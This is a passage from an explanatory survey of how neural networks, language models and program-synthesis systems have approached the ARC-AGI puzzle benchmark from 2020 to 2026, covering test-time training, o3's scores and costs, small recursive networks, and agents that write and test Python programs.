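The language models' errors looked more like people's. LeGris and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the training tasks, and found programs that reproduced 52% to 63% of the models' wrong answers. These programs were also shorter than the correct ones, and the most common fault was again using the wrong property. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned less before answering, its accuracy fell from 72% to 25%, and its errors came from simpler rules that fitted fewer demonstrations.

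The models' errors still differed somewhat from people's. Their faulty programs contained extra arithmetic two to three times as often, while people more often left out a single drawing or colouring step. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same task. Given a random pair with one of each, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not reliably beat chance for the two most accurate model set-ups.

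People and models also differed in which tasks they failed most often. The correlation between their success rates across the 400 training tasks was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty for both. The correlation between different model set-ups was 0.49 to 0.82.

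## Language models and other neural networks that answer directly

Neural networks could solve almost no ARC tasks when the first contest ran in 2020. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 that year, according to Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024). No entry based on a neural network scored above 1% on the private set in the 2020 Kaggle contest. Four years later, GPT-4o scored 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% on the semi-private set, still below the 17% that Wind's program, the 2020 winner, scored on the same tasks.

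Language models have since improved, and the leading ones in 2026 score above 90%. Chollet argues that the earlier models failed because they could not combine procedures in new ways, as an ARC task requires. In his account, a language model stores millions of small procedures learned from human writing, and a prompt retrieves one of them for the model to apply.

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, in *The LLM ARChitect*, attribute more of the difficulty to how the puzzles are presented to the model. A language model reads a grid as one long string, so the cells of a vertical line end up far apart. It also reads text in chunks called tokens, and a single token can cover up to three digits, which groups cells in ways unrelated to the picture. Their team, the ARChitects, changed the format of the puzzles and trained the network on the hidden tasks. Their entry won the 2024 contest with 53.5%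 on the private set of ARC-AGI-1.

### Test-time training, step by step

The ARChitects started from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64 or fewer and gave each cell its own token, so that digits could no longer merge into one token.

They then trained the model on extra puzzles. Hodel had written Re-ARC, a set of generators that produce new grids for each of the 400 public training tasks. The contest entry learned from about 294,000 Re-ARC examples, plus 51,000 based on the public evaluation tasks and 23,000 based on ConceptARC. A later version also used 200,000 puzzles from ARC-Heavy, a collection generated with language models. That version scored 56.5%, but its run finished after the deadline.

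Many of these examples are transformed copies. The ARChitects rotated or reflected all the grids of a task in the same way, swapped colours consistently, and changed the order of the demonstration pairs. In a rotated copy, "blocks fall to the bottom" may become "blocks slide to the right", but one rule still links every input to its output. A task with three demonstration pairs has 48 versions before any recolouring, because the grids have eight orientations and the pairs have six orders.

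All of this happens before the contest. Test-time training begins on Kaggle's machine, where the program receives the hidden tasks. It can read their demonstration pairs but not the answers to the test inputs. In the toy task with two-by-two grids, the network reads the first pair and the second input, then predicts the second output. The program already has the correct output, four cells of colour 4, so it can measure the error and adjust the weights to make that output more likely. It does the same with the other demonstrations and with transformed copies of them.

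To save memory, the program keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation. It goes through the data four times, with the hidden tasks split evenly between two graphics processors. This takes about five hours and 20 minutes of the 12 allowed. The ARChitects also tried fine-tuning separately for each task, which raised the score slightly but took too long.

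### Finding and choosing answers

After the training, the program generates candidate answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Programs usually pick the most likely token each time or draw one at random according to these probabilities. Always picking the most likely token gives only one answer, which a single wrong token can ruin. Random draws may produce the same grid repeatedly and miss a better one.

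The ARChitects instead used a depth-first search, which follows each possible sequence of tokens until its probability falls below a cut-off, such as 10%. Suppose in the toy task the network gives colour 8 a probability of 0.9 for each of the first three cells. For the last cell, it gives black (0) a probability of 0.6 and colour 8 only 0.35. The wrong grid, 8, 8, 8, 0, has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.44, and the right one has about 0.26. Both are above the cut-off, so the search keeps both. At most ten grids can have a probability of 10% or more, so the list stays short.

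To rank the candidates, the program calculates how likely each one is in eight transformed versions of the task. If *P*<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*) is the probability of candidate *S* in version *i*, its score is

*P*<sub>1</sub>(*S*) × *P*<sub>2</sub>(*S*) × … × *P*<sub>8</sub>(*S*)

Suppose a rotated version of the toy task gives the wrong grid a probability of 0.02 and the right one 0.5. Over the two versions, the wrong grid scores about 0.009 and the right one 0.13, so the right one now ranks first. With two guesses allowed, the solver would have submitted both grids anyway, but on a task with more candidates the ranking decides which ones it submits. Comparing grids across versions partly makes up for not having a program to check.

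Franzen and colleagues measured the effect on 100 public evaluation tasks they had kept out of the training data. The search found the right answer to about 80 of them. The program scored 60.5 when it chose its two guesses without the transformed versions and 72.5 when it used them. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same data scored 63.5. These results may be slightly too high, because the other 300 public evaluation tasks were in the training data and may share ideas with the 100.

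Another of their models had not been trained on any of the public evaluation tasks beforehand. After test-time training on those tasks' demonstrations, it solved 218 of the 400 tasks (54.5%), compared with 39% for Wind's program.

A model page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, describes a smaller network, with 50 million parameters, that solved 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks without test-time training. It solved 47.75% with test-time training and 128 candidate answers from transformed copies of each task. These figures don't show how much each addition contributed. A network with 440 million parameters reached only 9.25% without either, though it had trained on less data.

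These results give some support to both explanations of the early failures. Changing a puzzle's orientation helps, as expected if the text format hides some of its visual structure. The large gains from training on the demonstrations suggest that the weights before that training did not contain a ready procedure for most tasks.

### When neural networks overtook hand-built search

On the private set of ARC-AGI-1, neural networks clearly passed the best hand-built search in the summer of 2024. Before that year's contest the two were roughly level, with the overall record only two or three points above the best hand-built ensembles. The record was 39% on 21 June 2024, and on 19 July ARC Prize announced that the MindsAI team had passed 40%. No hand-built program had scored that high, and Liukis's entry later in the contest reached only 40%.

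MindsAI also used test-time training. Its members J. Cole and M. Osman describe their system in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*. The team scored 55.5% on the private set in the 2024 contest, two points above the ARChitects. Prizewinners had to publish their code, and MindsAI chose not to, so it received no prize and the ARChitects took first place.

The ARChitects finished 13.5 points ahead of Liukis, a gap of about two standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Tuning to the private set does not seem to explain the ARChitects' score either, since their system scored 56% on the semi-private set.

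By the end of 2024, a large ensemble of Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set, according to ARC Prize. Like the 49% for 2020, this may be the share of tasks that at least one entry solved.

### OpenAI's o3

Commercial models' scores also jumped in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1. It tested the model with both six and 1,024 samples, or separate attempts, per task.

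| ARC-AGI-1 tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $27 |
| Semi-private, 100 | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation, 400 | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | $22 |
| Public evaluation, 400 | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | $1,900 |

The extra samples raised the semi-private score by about 12 tasks and the total cost from $2,680 to $456,000. Only the cheaper run was within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

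Published cost figures for o3 vary widely because the preview had no official price. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* quotes the original figure of $6,677 for the six-sample run on the public tasks, or $17 per task. ARC Prize's revised table lists $66,772 for the same run. That figure is probably left over from an earlier revision, since the other rows match the price ARC Prize now uses, $80 per million tokens. At that price, the run's 111 million tokens cost $8,880, or $22 per task, as shown above.

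OpenAI has not fully explained how o3 works. Chollet guesses that it searches among many possible chains of thought (the model's written workings), with another model judging which ones look promising. He regards each chain as a program in ordinary language. On this view, o3 somewhat resembles Wind's program. But nobody can run such a chain on the demonstrations and get a definite pass or fail, so the judging model may accept a wrong one.

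The preview's training data also included 75% of the public training set, about 300 tasks. This broke no rule, and the ARChitects had used far more ARC material. But training on ARC tasks makes it harder to tell how much of the rise came from better reasoning in general, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 doesn't settle this either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC, but the model also used less computing power per answer and had extra training for use as a chatbot. Any of these changes could have lowered the score.

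At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the tasks answered first tended to be the easy ones. On tasks that both settings completed, the high setting used more tokens than the medium setting to reach the same answers.

### NVARC and the 2025 contest

The released o3 lost most of its lead over Wind's program on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The first large gains within Kaggle's limits came from test-time training. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per task. NVIDIA, which employs both team members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, says that score is from the public leaderboard, but ARC Prize lists it as the private result.

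NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 system, using a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, half as many as the 2024 model. It relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles and combined the language model with parts of a much smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model, according to ARC Prize (2025).

The ARChitects came second with a different type of language model, a masked diffusion model. It starts with a grid of hidden cells and fills them in over several rounds, so it doesn't have to write the cells in order. MindsAI came third, again with test-time training. The fourth- and fifth-place teams scored only 6.67% and 6.53%.

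The $0.20 covers only the computing at test time. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde objects to cost comparisons of this kind because a developer can spend any amount on training beforehand. The objection applies even more to commercial models, whose training is far more expensive.

### Small networks trained on ARC puzzles

Several researchers have built systems without a pretrained language model. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and was not trained on ordinary text. It keeps a draft of the output grid and a separate set of working numbers. In each round, it updates the working numbers several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then revises the draft. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, so it can correct earlier mistakes. On the public evaluation sets, TRM scored 45% for ARC-AGI-1 and 8% for ARC-AGI-2.

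TRM needs a lot of training for its size. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), R. McGovern puts the original training at about 750,000 steps with 768 examples each, while the contest leaves time for about 15,000 steps with 384 each, or about one hundredth as many examples. One solution is to train the network on public puzzles in advance and only fine-tune it on the hidden ones.

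The network in mvakde's experiment is a transformer, the same general type of network that underlies language models, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. After an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, it solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks, and it scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Training and answering cost 67 cents in total. Because this network matches TRM without TRM's repeated revision, mvakde doubts that revision explains TRM's success. TRM's stated size of 7 million trained numbers is also open to dispute, because by mvakde's count it leaves out more than 100 million others.

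Much of mvakde's result depends on two features. The network encodes each cell's position with three coordinates instead of its place in a single string, and it learns a set of numbers for each task. Removing either feature lowered the score from 44% to 24%. The size of the drop without the coordinates supports Franzen and colleagues' point that reading a grid as a string makes ARC harder. When mvakde trained the network on each task separately, it solved only 20% of them.

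CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and A. Gu, starts each puzzle with 76,000 random weights and trains them on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. The training favours the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. AlexNot also uses this idea, but it searches through programs instead of gradually adjusting weights. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that CompressARC scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

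TRM and mvakde's network thus solved slightly more of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks than Wind's program did, without using text from the internet or a list of hand-written grid operations. People still supplied some knowledge of the puzzles, for example by choosing transformations that preserve the rules. Such networks long scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, but in late 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest leaderboard (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

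### Scores in late 2026

Commercial models have improved much faster on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize published scores and costs for the reasoning models of June 2025, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported them for xAI's Grok 4 that August. The 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists no costs.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | April 2025 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
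| Claude Opus 4 | June 2025 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 89.2% | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 92.5% | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 95.8% | not listed |

From April to December 2025, the best score rose about thirteenfold while the cost per task stayed at roughly two to four dollars. GPT-6.2's score is equivalent to solving 115 of the 120 semi-private tasks, well above the 66% that people averaged in ARC Prize's study.

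Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They probably fail on the same one or two puzzles, which may be unusually hard or have a disputable answer. The older set therefore no longer separates the leading models, though ARC-AGI-2 still separates them from some others. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, four points behind the leaders, but 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, almost 18 points behind GPT-6.2.

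Some new models still do badly. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, listed in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2, not far above Wind's program on either set. Familiarity with ARC's format may explain part of the leading models' scores.

Kaggle entries nearly caught up with the leading commercial models in 2026. The contest's computing budget is $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Within the contest limits, Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. Some of the strongest entries, such as Frieder's agents, write programs instead of predicting the output grid directly.

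## Language models that write and test programs

Wind's program tried every chain of operations it could reach, without estimating which ones suited the puzzle. A language model can be more selective. It reads the demonstration pairs and writes a short program, usually in Python, that might turn each input into its output. A computer then runs the program on the demonstration inputs. If every result matches, the program's output for the test input becomes a candidate answer. If some don't, the model can look at the wrong grids and revise its code.

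Using a language model to write and test programs is still program synthesis, because an explicit program produces the answer. But nobody has to write a list of primitives, and what the model learned in training determines which programs it tries.

### One puzzle searched both ways

In the invented puzzle from the 2020 search, the solver has to keep the largest object, crop the grid to it and mirror it left to right. A language model's first attempt might look like this:

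```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.ndimage import label

def transform(grid):
    grid = np.array(grid)
    shapes, count = label(grid != 0)
    sizes = [np.sum(shapes == i) for i in range(1, count + 1)]
    rows, cols = np.where(shapes == 1 + np.argmax(sizes))
    return grid[rows.min():rows.max()+1, cols.min():cols.max()+1]
```

The function `label`, from a standard Python library, numbers the groups of touching cells. The next lines count the cells in each group, find the rows and columns that the largest group covers, and cut out that rectangle. On the first demonstration, the result has the right size but the wrong orientation, so four of its six cells are wrong.

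Wind's program reached the same half-finished answer in its second round. It had no way to detect that this piece was one step from the solution, so it extended all the other pieces too, and there are up to 2.9 million chains of three operations. A language model given the wrong grid next to the correct one may detect that they are mirror images and add `[:, ::-1]` to the end of the last line, which reverses the order of the columns. This second program is correct and reproduces both demonstrations.

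However, each attempt takes far more computation. Wind's program generated about 29,000 pieces a second on ordinary hardware, while a large language model takes seconds on expensive processors to write one program.

Python also has conditions and loops, which Wind's chains lacked. A rule such as "colour the object red if it has six cells and blue otherwise" takes a line or two. But the number of possible Python programs has no practical limit, and almost none of them do anything sensible to a grid, so the method works only if the model's guesses are already close to the right program. The check on the demonstrations is also no stricter, so a wrong program can still pass it.

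### Greenblatt's experiment

Greenblatt ran the first large test of this approach on ARC in June 2024. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes his system, which had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each task. He built it in about six days and estimated that the whole project cost around $40,000.

Greenblatt put most of his work into the prompt, which was about 30,000 tokens long. In it he wrote out the reasoning for several examples step by step, and asked GPT-4o to work out the rule, plan the code and then write it. He used one version for tasks in which the grid changes size and another for tasks in which it doesn't.

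GPT-4o received each grid as text as well as a picture, because it read pictures badly and could not extract the colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12. For tasks whose input and output grids are the same size, the text gave every cell a spreadsheet-style name, such as A7. The text also listed the cells of each connected shape, and some prompts listed the cells that change between input and output. Because Greenblatt's code had already divided the grid into objects, these lists gave GPT-4o a little of the core knowledge that Wind had put into his operations.

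The system first collected 5,120 programs per task, then picked 12 promising failures for GPT-4o to repair. To find them, it ranked the failed programs on each demonstration by the number of wrong cells and took the geometric mean of each program's ranks. A program that came first, fourth and second on three demonstrations would get a score of 2, the cube root of 1 × 4 × 2. The system showed GPT-4o each chosen program's output alongside the correct output, and GPT-4o wrote about 3,040 revised versions in total. The system skipped this step when at least 32 programs already fitted a task's demonstrations.

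Counting wrong cells is a crude way to choose between programs, because a program that needs only one small fix can still get many cells wrong.

Finally, the system ran every program that fitted all the demonstrations on the test input and submitted the three most common outputs. Correct programs all produce the same grid, however they are written, while programs that fit by accident often produce wrong grids that differ from one another. This kind of voting can therefore pick out the right answer without a measure of complexity like the one Wind used.

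Greenblatt measured each version of the system on 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks that he had not used during development.

| Version | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts, then revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

Revision raised the score more than any other change, and more than Greenblatt had expected. It solved about a fifth of the tasks that the first drafts had missed, adding 13 points. Greenblatt estimated that without revision, the best prompt would need 100,000 programs per task to reach 50%. By that estimate, about 3,000 repairs were as effective as more than 90,000 new attempts.

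The system scored 50% with three guesses and 48% with two. The 50% score has a standard error of five points. The system solved 72% of easier tasks from the public training set.

Readers of the post pointed out that the system behind the earlier record of 34% on the private set had scored about 52% on the public evaluation set. Greenblatt agreed and wrote that he would not have claimed a record if he had known this. GPT-4o may also have seen the public tasks and their answers in training.

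A run on the semi-private set helped with both problems. According to ARC Prize, Greenblatt's system scored 43% there with 2,048 programs per task. The drop from 50% is small enough to be due to chance, and this run also used only a quarter as many programs. Wind's program fell from 39% to 17% between the same two sets. Memorised answers therefore can't explain much of the score of Greenblatt's system, and its prompts seem to have been less closely fitted to the public tasks than Wind's operations were.

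GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private tasks when it wrote its answers directly. It scored more than eight times as high when it wrote thousands of programs and a computer tested them, but this took far more computing. Greenblatt estimated that his system used over 1,000 times as much computing per problem as earlier work on ARC, and noted that the earlier methods might also have improved with that much.

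### The forecast of 100 million programs

Greenblatt also measured how the score rose with the number of programs, using his best prompt and no revision. Each doubling solved about three more tasks in every hundred. Since that prompt solved 34% with 2,048 programs, its score with *n* programs is roughly

*s*(*n*) = 34 + 3 log<sub>2</sub>(*n*/2,048)

Revision then solves a fifth of the remaining puzzles, so the final score is *s* + 0.2(100 − *s*), or 20 + 0.8*s*. With 5,120 programs the formula gives 50%, which matches the score Greenblatt found.

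According to the line, high scores require a very large number of programs. Greenblatt calculated that 70% would take about two million programs per task. To reach 85%, the threshold for ARC Prize's grand prize, the first drafts would have to solve 81.25% of tasks. That is 47.25 points above 34%, or 15.75 doublings, which comes to about 113 million programs per task. In the autumn of 2024, ARC Prize also estimated that about 100 million programs per task would be needed, and took this as a sign that such a search was impractical.

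The calculation extends a trend measured over a few thousand programs to 50,000 times as many. The trend can't follow a straight line indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and it could flatten well before then. ARC Prize argued that accuracy keeps rising with more attempts as long as something outside the model can recognise the right answer. On ARC, the demonstration pairs can only be used to rule out programs that don't fit them, so the system may find the right program and still submit the output of a wrong one that also fits.

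The forecast of what it would take to reach 85% was out of date within months. In December 2024, the preview of o3 scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts per task, about one hundred-thousandth of the predicted 100 million. Its attempts were very expensive, and they were long written workings, so they are not directly comparable to short programs. The forecast had varied only the number of attempts and kept the model fixed. It may well have been right about GPT-4o, but o3 was a better model. Greenblatt had allowed for such improvement, and gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would do substantially better on ARC.

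### Berman's evolving programs and instructions

Greenblatt's system revised each program only once, but Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, made revision central to his. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), he recalls reading about Greenblatt's result and wondering whether the leading models could already solve ARC if pushed hard enough.

His system has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a generation of Python programs, which a computer scores on the demonstrations. The best programs go back into the prompt with their mistakes, and Claude uses them to write the next generation. The second-place team of 2020 also evolved programs, but its algorithm changed them at random and kept the changes that improved them. Claude can read the code and the wrong output and change the line that seems to be at fault.

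Favole and colleagues report that Berman's system scored 53.6%, then the record on ARC Prize's leaderboard for commercial models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 14% answering directly. Berman's lead over Greenblatt is harder to interpret, because the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about seven points and the systems used different language models.

For ARC-AGI-2, Berman replaced the Python programs with instructions in plain English, because he had found that many of the new rules are easy to describe but awkward to write as code. For example, the rule for a puzzle with a legend can fit in one sentence: "Give each grey shape the colour of the block with the same number of holes, and delete it if there is no such block." A Python version has to locate the legend, separate its blocks, count the holes in every shape and match the counts, and an error in any of these steps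 makes the output wrong.

English instructions also have a drawback, since a computer can't execute them. A language model has to follow them on each demonstration input, and the system compares the resulting grids with the correct outputs. A correct instruction looks wrong if the model makes a mistake following it, and a poor instruction may pass if the model fills in something it left out. The method can express more rules, but it loses the exact check that made program synthesis attractive.

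The English version, using xAI's Grok 4, scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at about $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Grok 4 on its own had scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2 to $4 per task, so repeated revision nearly doubled the score at a higher price.

Switching to English may not have been necessary. Favole and colleagues describe a system by a developer named Pang that combines Berman's kind of evolution with a growing library of reusable programs, an idea taken from DreamCoder. Pang's system scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it was only about four tasks behind Berman's.

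Favole and colleagues also mention a way to divide the work that takes less computation. A language model writes a few programs in a small DSL, and a genetic algorithm develops them without calling the model again. Because the DSL has a fixed format, a random change always yields a valid program, so a graphics processor can run 8,000 candidates per generation. This method keeps the model's initial guess and the speed of the older searches, but the later changes are random, as they were in those searches.

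ARC Prize made "refinement loops" the theme of its 2025 results and described refinement as intelligence "from an information theory perspective". The term covers any system that repeatedly improves an answer using feedback, including the Tiny Recursive Model, which writes no programs. It is too broad to explain much about why these systems work. The gains from revision in Greenblatt's experiment are more specific evidence, because he measured the same system with and without revision.

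### Training a model on its own attempts

A search of this kind normally leaves the model unchanged, so GPT-4o was no better at ARC after writing 8,000 programs for a task than before. SOAR, a system by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, trains the model on its own attempts. It won second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

SOAR alternates between two phases. In the first, a language model writes and revises programs in an evolutionary search, much as in Berman's system. In the second, SOAR turns the attempts, including failed ones, into training examples. Suppose the model answers the toy task with "fill the grid with colour 1", which fits the first demonstration but fails on the other two. SOAR can replace the original outputs with the ones this program produces, creating a new puzzle that the program solves. Training on many such pairs makes the model better at writing programs for a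 given set of grids. SOAR also trains the model to revise programs, then starts the next search with the improved model.

According to ARC Prize, SOAR raised open models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 to as much as 52%, with no hand-built DSL and no collection of human solutions. That is close to Berman's 53.6%, even though SOAR used models that anyone can download. However, the training examples come from programs that the model could already write, so a concept that never appears in its attempts will not appear in the new puzzles either.

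*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) gives reasons for caution about generated training data. For the 2026 Kaggle contest, Nguyen and Trinh built 12,000 rules in a DSL and used them to make 95,993 puzzles. Each rule had to behave differently from all the others on a fixed set of test inputs. Each puzzle's demonstrations had to exclude a shortlist of similar rules, and twelve simple shortcut solvers had to fail on the puzzle. Of 89,600 candidate rules in the main batch, 29,423 duplicated another rule once rotations and reflections were taken into account, though no two had the same code. Wind had found the same redundancy among his chains of operations.

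The generated corpus didn't help NVARC's network. Further training on 1,920 real tasks raised the network's average score on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 from 28.96 to 31.72, and better use of the hardware brought it to 33.06. No version that also trained on the generated puzzles did better. Those puzzles may have been too unlike the real ones. The output is the same size as the input in 69.8% of pairs in the public evaluation set, but in only 10.2% of pairs in the generated corpus. NVARC's network predicts grids directly, so the corpus could still help a model that writes programs.

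### Programs and direct answers solve different tasks

In 2024, Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues compared training a model to write a program for each puzzle with training a model to predict the output grid, using the same generated puzzles for both. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the team had a language model write new puzzle generators based on a set of seed programs, then trained a separate model for each approach.

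Li and colleagues built the two models with the same network design and size and trained them on the same puzzles, but the models solved different kinds of tasks. The program writer did better on tasks that require exact computation or combine several concepts, while the direct predictor did better on tasks that depend on a looser visual impression.

This division makes sense given how each method works. A few lines of Python can count seven objects and draw a bar seven cells long without error, while a network that writes the grid cell by cell may miscount. But when a task asks for a clean version of a noisy picture, a network can learn roughly what clean pictures look like, while a programmer would have to define noise precisely. The comparison is better evidence of a real difference than the overlap between GPT-4 and DreamCoder, because those two systems differed in almost every way.

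The difference is useful because the contest allows two answers to each test input. In one of Nguyen and Trinh's systems, a reasoning model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, first works out the output grid directly. It then writes a Python program for the same task, which the system tests on the demonstrations. If the program passes, its output can serve as the second answer. Nguyen and Trinh found that these second answers were usually right.

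Nguyen and Trinh's system scored 44.03% on the semi-private tasks, up from 26.81% at the start. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the same model without the contest's time limit, at $0.45 per task. Part of the improvement came from training the model on 1,036 of its own workings that had led to correct answers. Most came from how the system ran the model, including the program check and better control of how long the model could think. The overall score doesn't separate these contributions.

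### The 2026 contest

Kaggle's limits rule out Greenblatt's approach of writing thousands of programs. The 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2, like the 2025 contest, gave each entry four L4 processors and 12 hours for 240 tasks. On that hardware, Nguyen and Trinh got about 490 tokens per second from Qwen3.8-27B, or 21 million tokens in 12 hours. That is about 88,000 tokens per task. A system writing 8,160 programs per task would have about 11 tokens for each program, hardly enough for one line. An entry therefore has to use its tokens for careful reasoning and a few programs.

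Memory is just as limited. Nguyen and Trinh's best entry used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many parts, called experts. Only a few of them process any one token, but all of them take up memory. They first cut the number of experts per layer from 512 to 384, based on how strongly each one contributed to the layer's output. They then cut it to 296 by dropping experts that ARC training tasks rarely used, while keeping those needed for writing programs. The model lost accuracy when they chose experts by frequency of use alone. The smaller model and a more compact way of storing its working data let the system hold 1.96 million tokens in memory instead of 0.55 million, so it could work on more tasks at once. With a tool that let the model test its programs, the entry scored 56.67%.

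Frieder started from the same model and scored 87.22%. In that entry, several agents work on a task independently. An agent here is a copy of the language model that can take a series of actions, such as writing a file, running it and reading the result. Each agent builds and tests programs for the transformation in its own workspace. A refiner stage then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate grids.

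Greenblatt's system ran a fixed procedure of drafting, ranking and repairing programs, while Frieder's agents can decide what to run next. On the invented puzzle, an agent could first write a few lines of code to list the objects and their sizes, then write the transformation, see the reversed shapes and fix the last line. The refiner can also help when two agents find programs that fit the demonstrations but produce different outputs for the test.

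To run a large model with many agents on four small processors, Frieder removed some of the network's experts and stored the rest at three bits per weight, then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. A smaller model predicted the next tokens to speed up the writing. One submission also used weights from reinforcement learning, which trained the model as an agent by reinforcing actions that led to success. Unlike the ARChitects' and NVARC's systems, Frieder's did not adjust its weights on the hidden tasks.

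Frieder's entry scored about 30 points more than Nguyen and Trinh's with the same starting model, hardware and set of tasks. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so it must come from the rest of the system, though it isn't clear which part. In *No Silver Bullets*, Frieder credits many complementary choices and doesn't single out program testing.

Both scores come from the public leaderboard, which uses the 120 semi-private tasks. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on those tasks, and Frieder's 87.22% is the best of several submissions, so selecting among runs may have raised both scores. In Nguyen and Trinh's tests, repeated runs of NVARC's network with the same set-up had a standard deviation of almost two points.

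The final ranking avoids this problem because it uses 120 private tasks on which contestants had received no feedback. ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. According to Faisal, the four teams above 85% shared a $150,000 bonus. The two Kaggle contests of 2026, one on ARC-AGI-2 and the other on its interactive successor ARC-AGI-3, drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams. *ARC Prize 2025* reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams for the single contest of 2025.

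Chen's score is almost four times the winning 2025 score of 24.03%. The hardware and time limit had not changed, so the improvement came from better models and better ways of using them. The standard error of the new score is about 2.6 points, by the estimate used for earlier contests.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from program synthesis, because neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which would fit a system that writes programs, one that retrains itself on the demonstrations, or one that does both. ARC Prize requires prizewinners to publish their code, so anyone can check the method. Frieder's result shows that agents that write and test programs can pass 85% on the semi-private set within the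 contest limits, but it doesn't show that the winner used such agents.

### Guided and blind search at equal cost

At the end of 2024, ARC Prize judged that program search guided by a language model had no clear advantage over blind search with similar computing power. The scores at the time made this plausible, since Liukis's hand-built search had reached 40% on the private set and Greenblatt's system 43% on the semi-private one.

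But those two results used different amounts of computing. Liukis's program ran on one Kaggle machine, while Greenblatt's sent thousands of long prompts per task to a commercial model. If anything, blind search achieved more per unit of computing. Berman's score of 53.6% was higher, but it also came from a commercial model outside Kaggle's limits.

The 2026 contest allows a fairer comparison because every entry ran under the same limits. Frieder's agents scored 87.22% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. No hand-built search has come close to that score on any of the benchmark's evaluation sets. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in a small part of the available time. It might solve more if it ran longer, though extra time did not help FairlySymbolic.

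So ARC Prize's judgement no longer holds on the harder puzzles. But Kaggle's limits don't count what companies pay to train the language model before the contest, or the months that people like Wind spent solving tasks by hand and turning what they noticed into code.

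## What an ARC score measures

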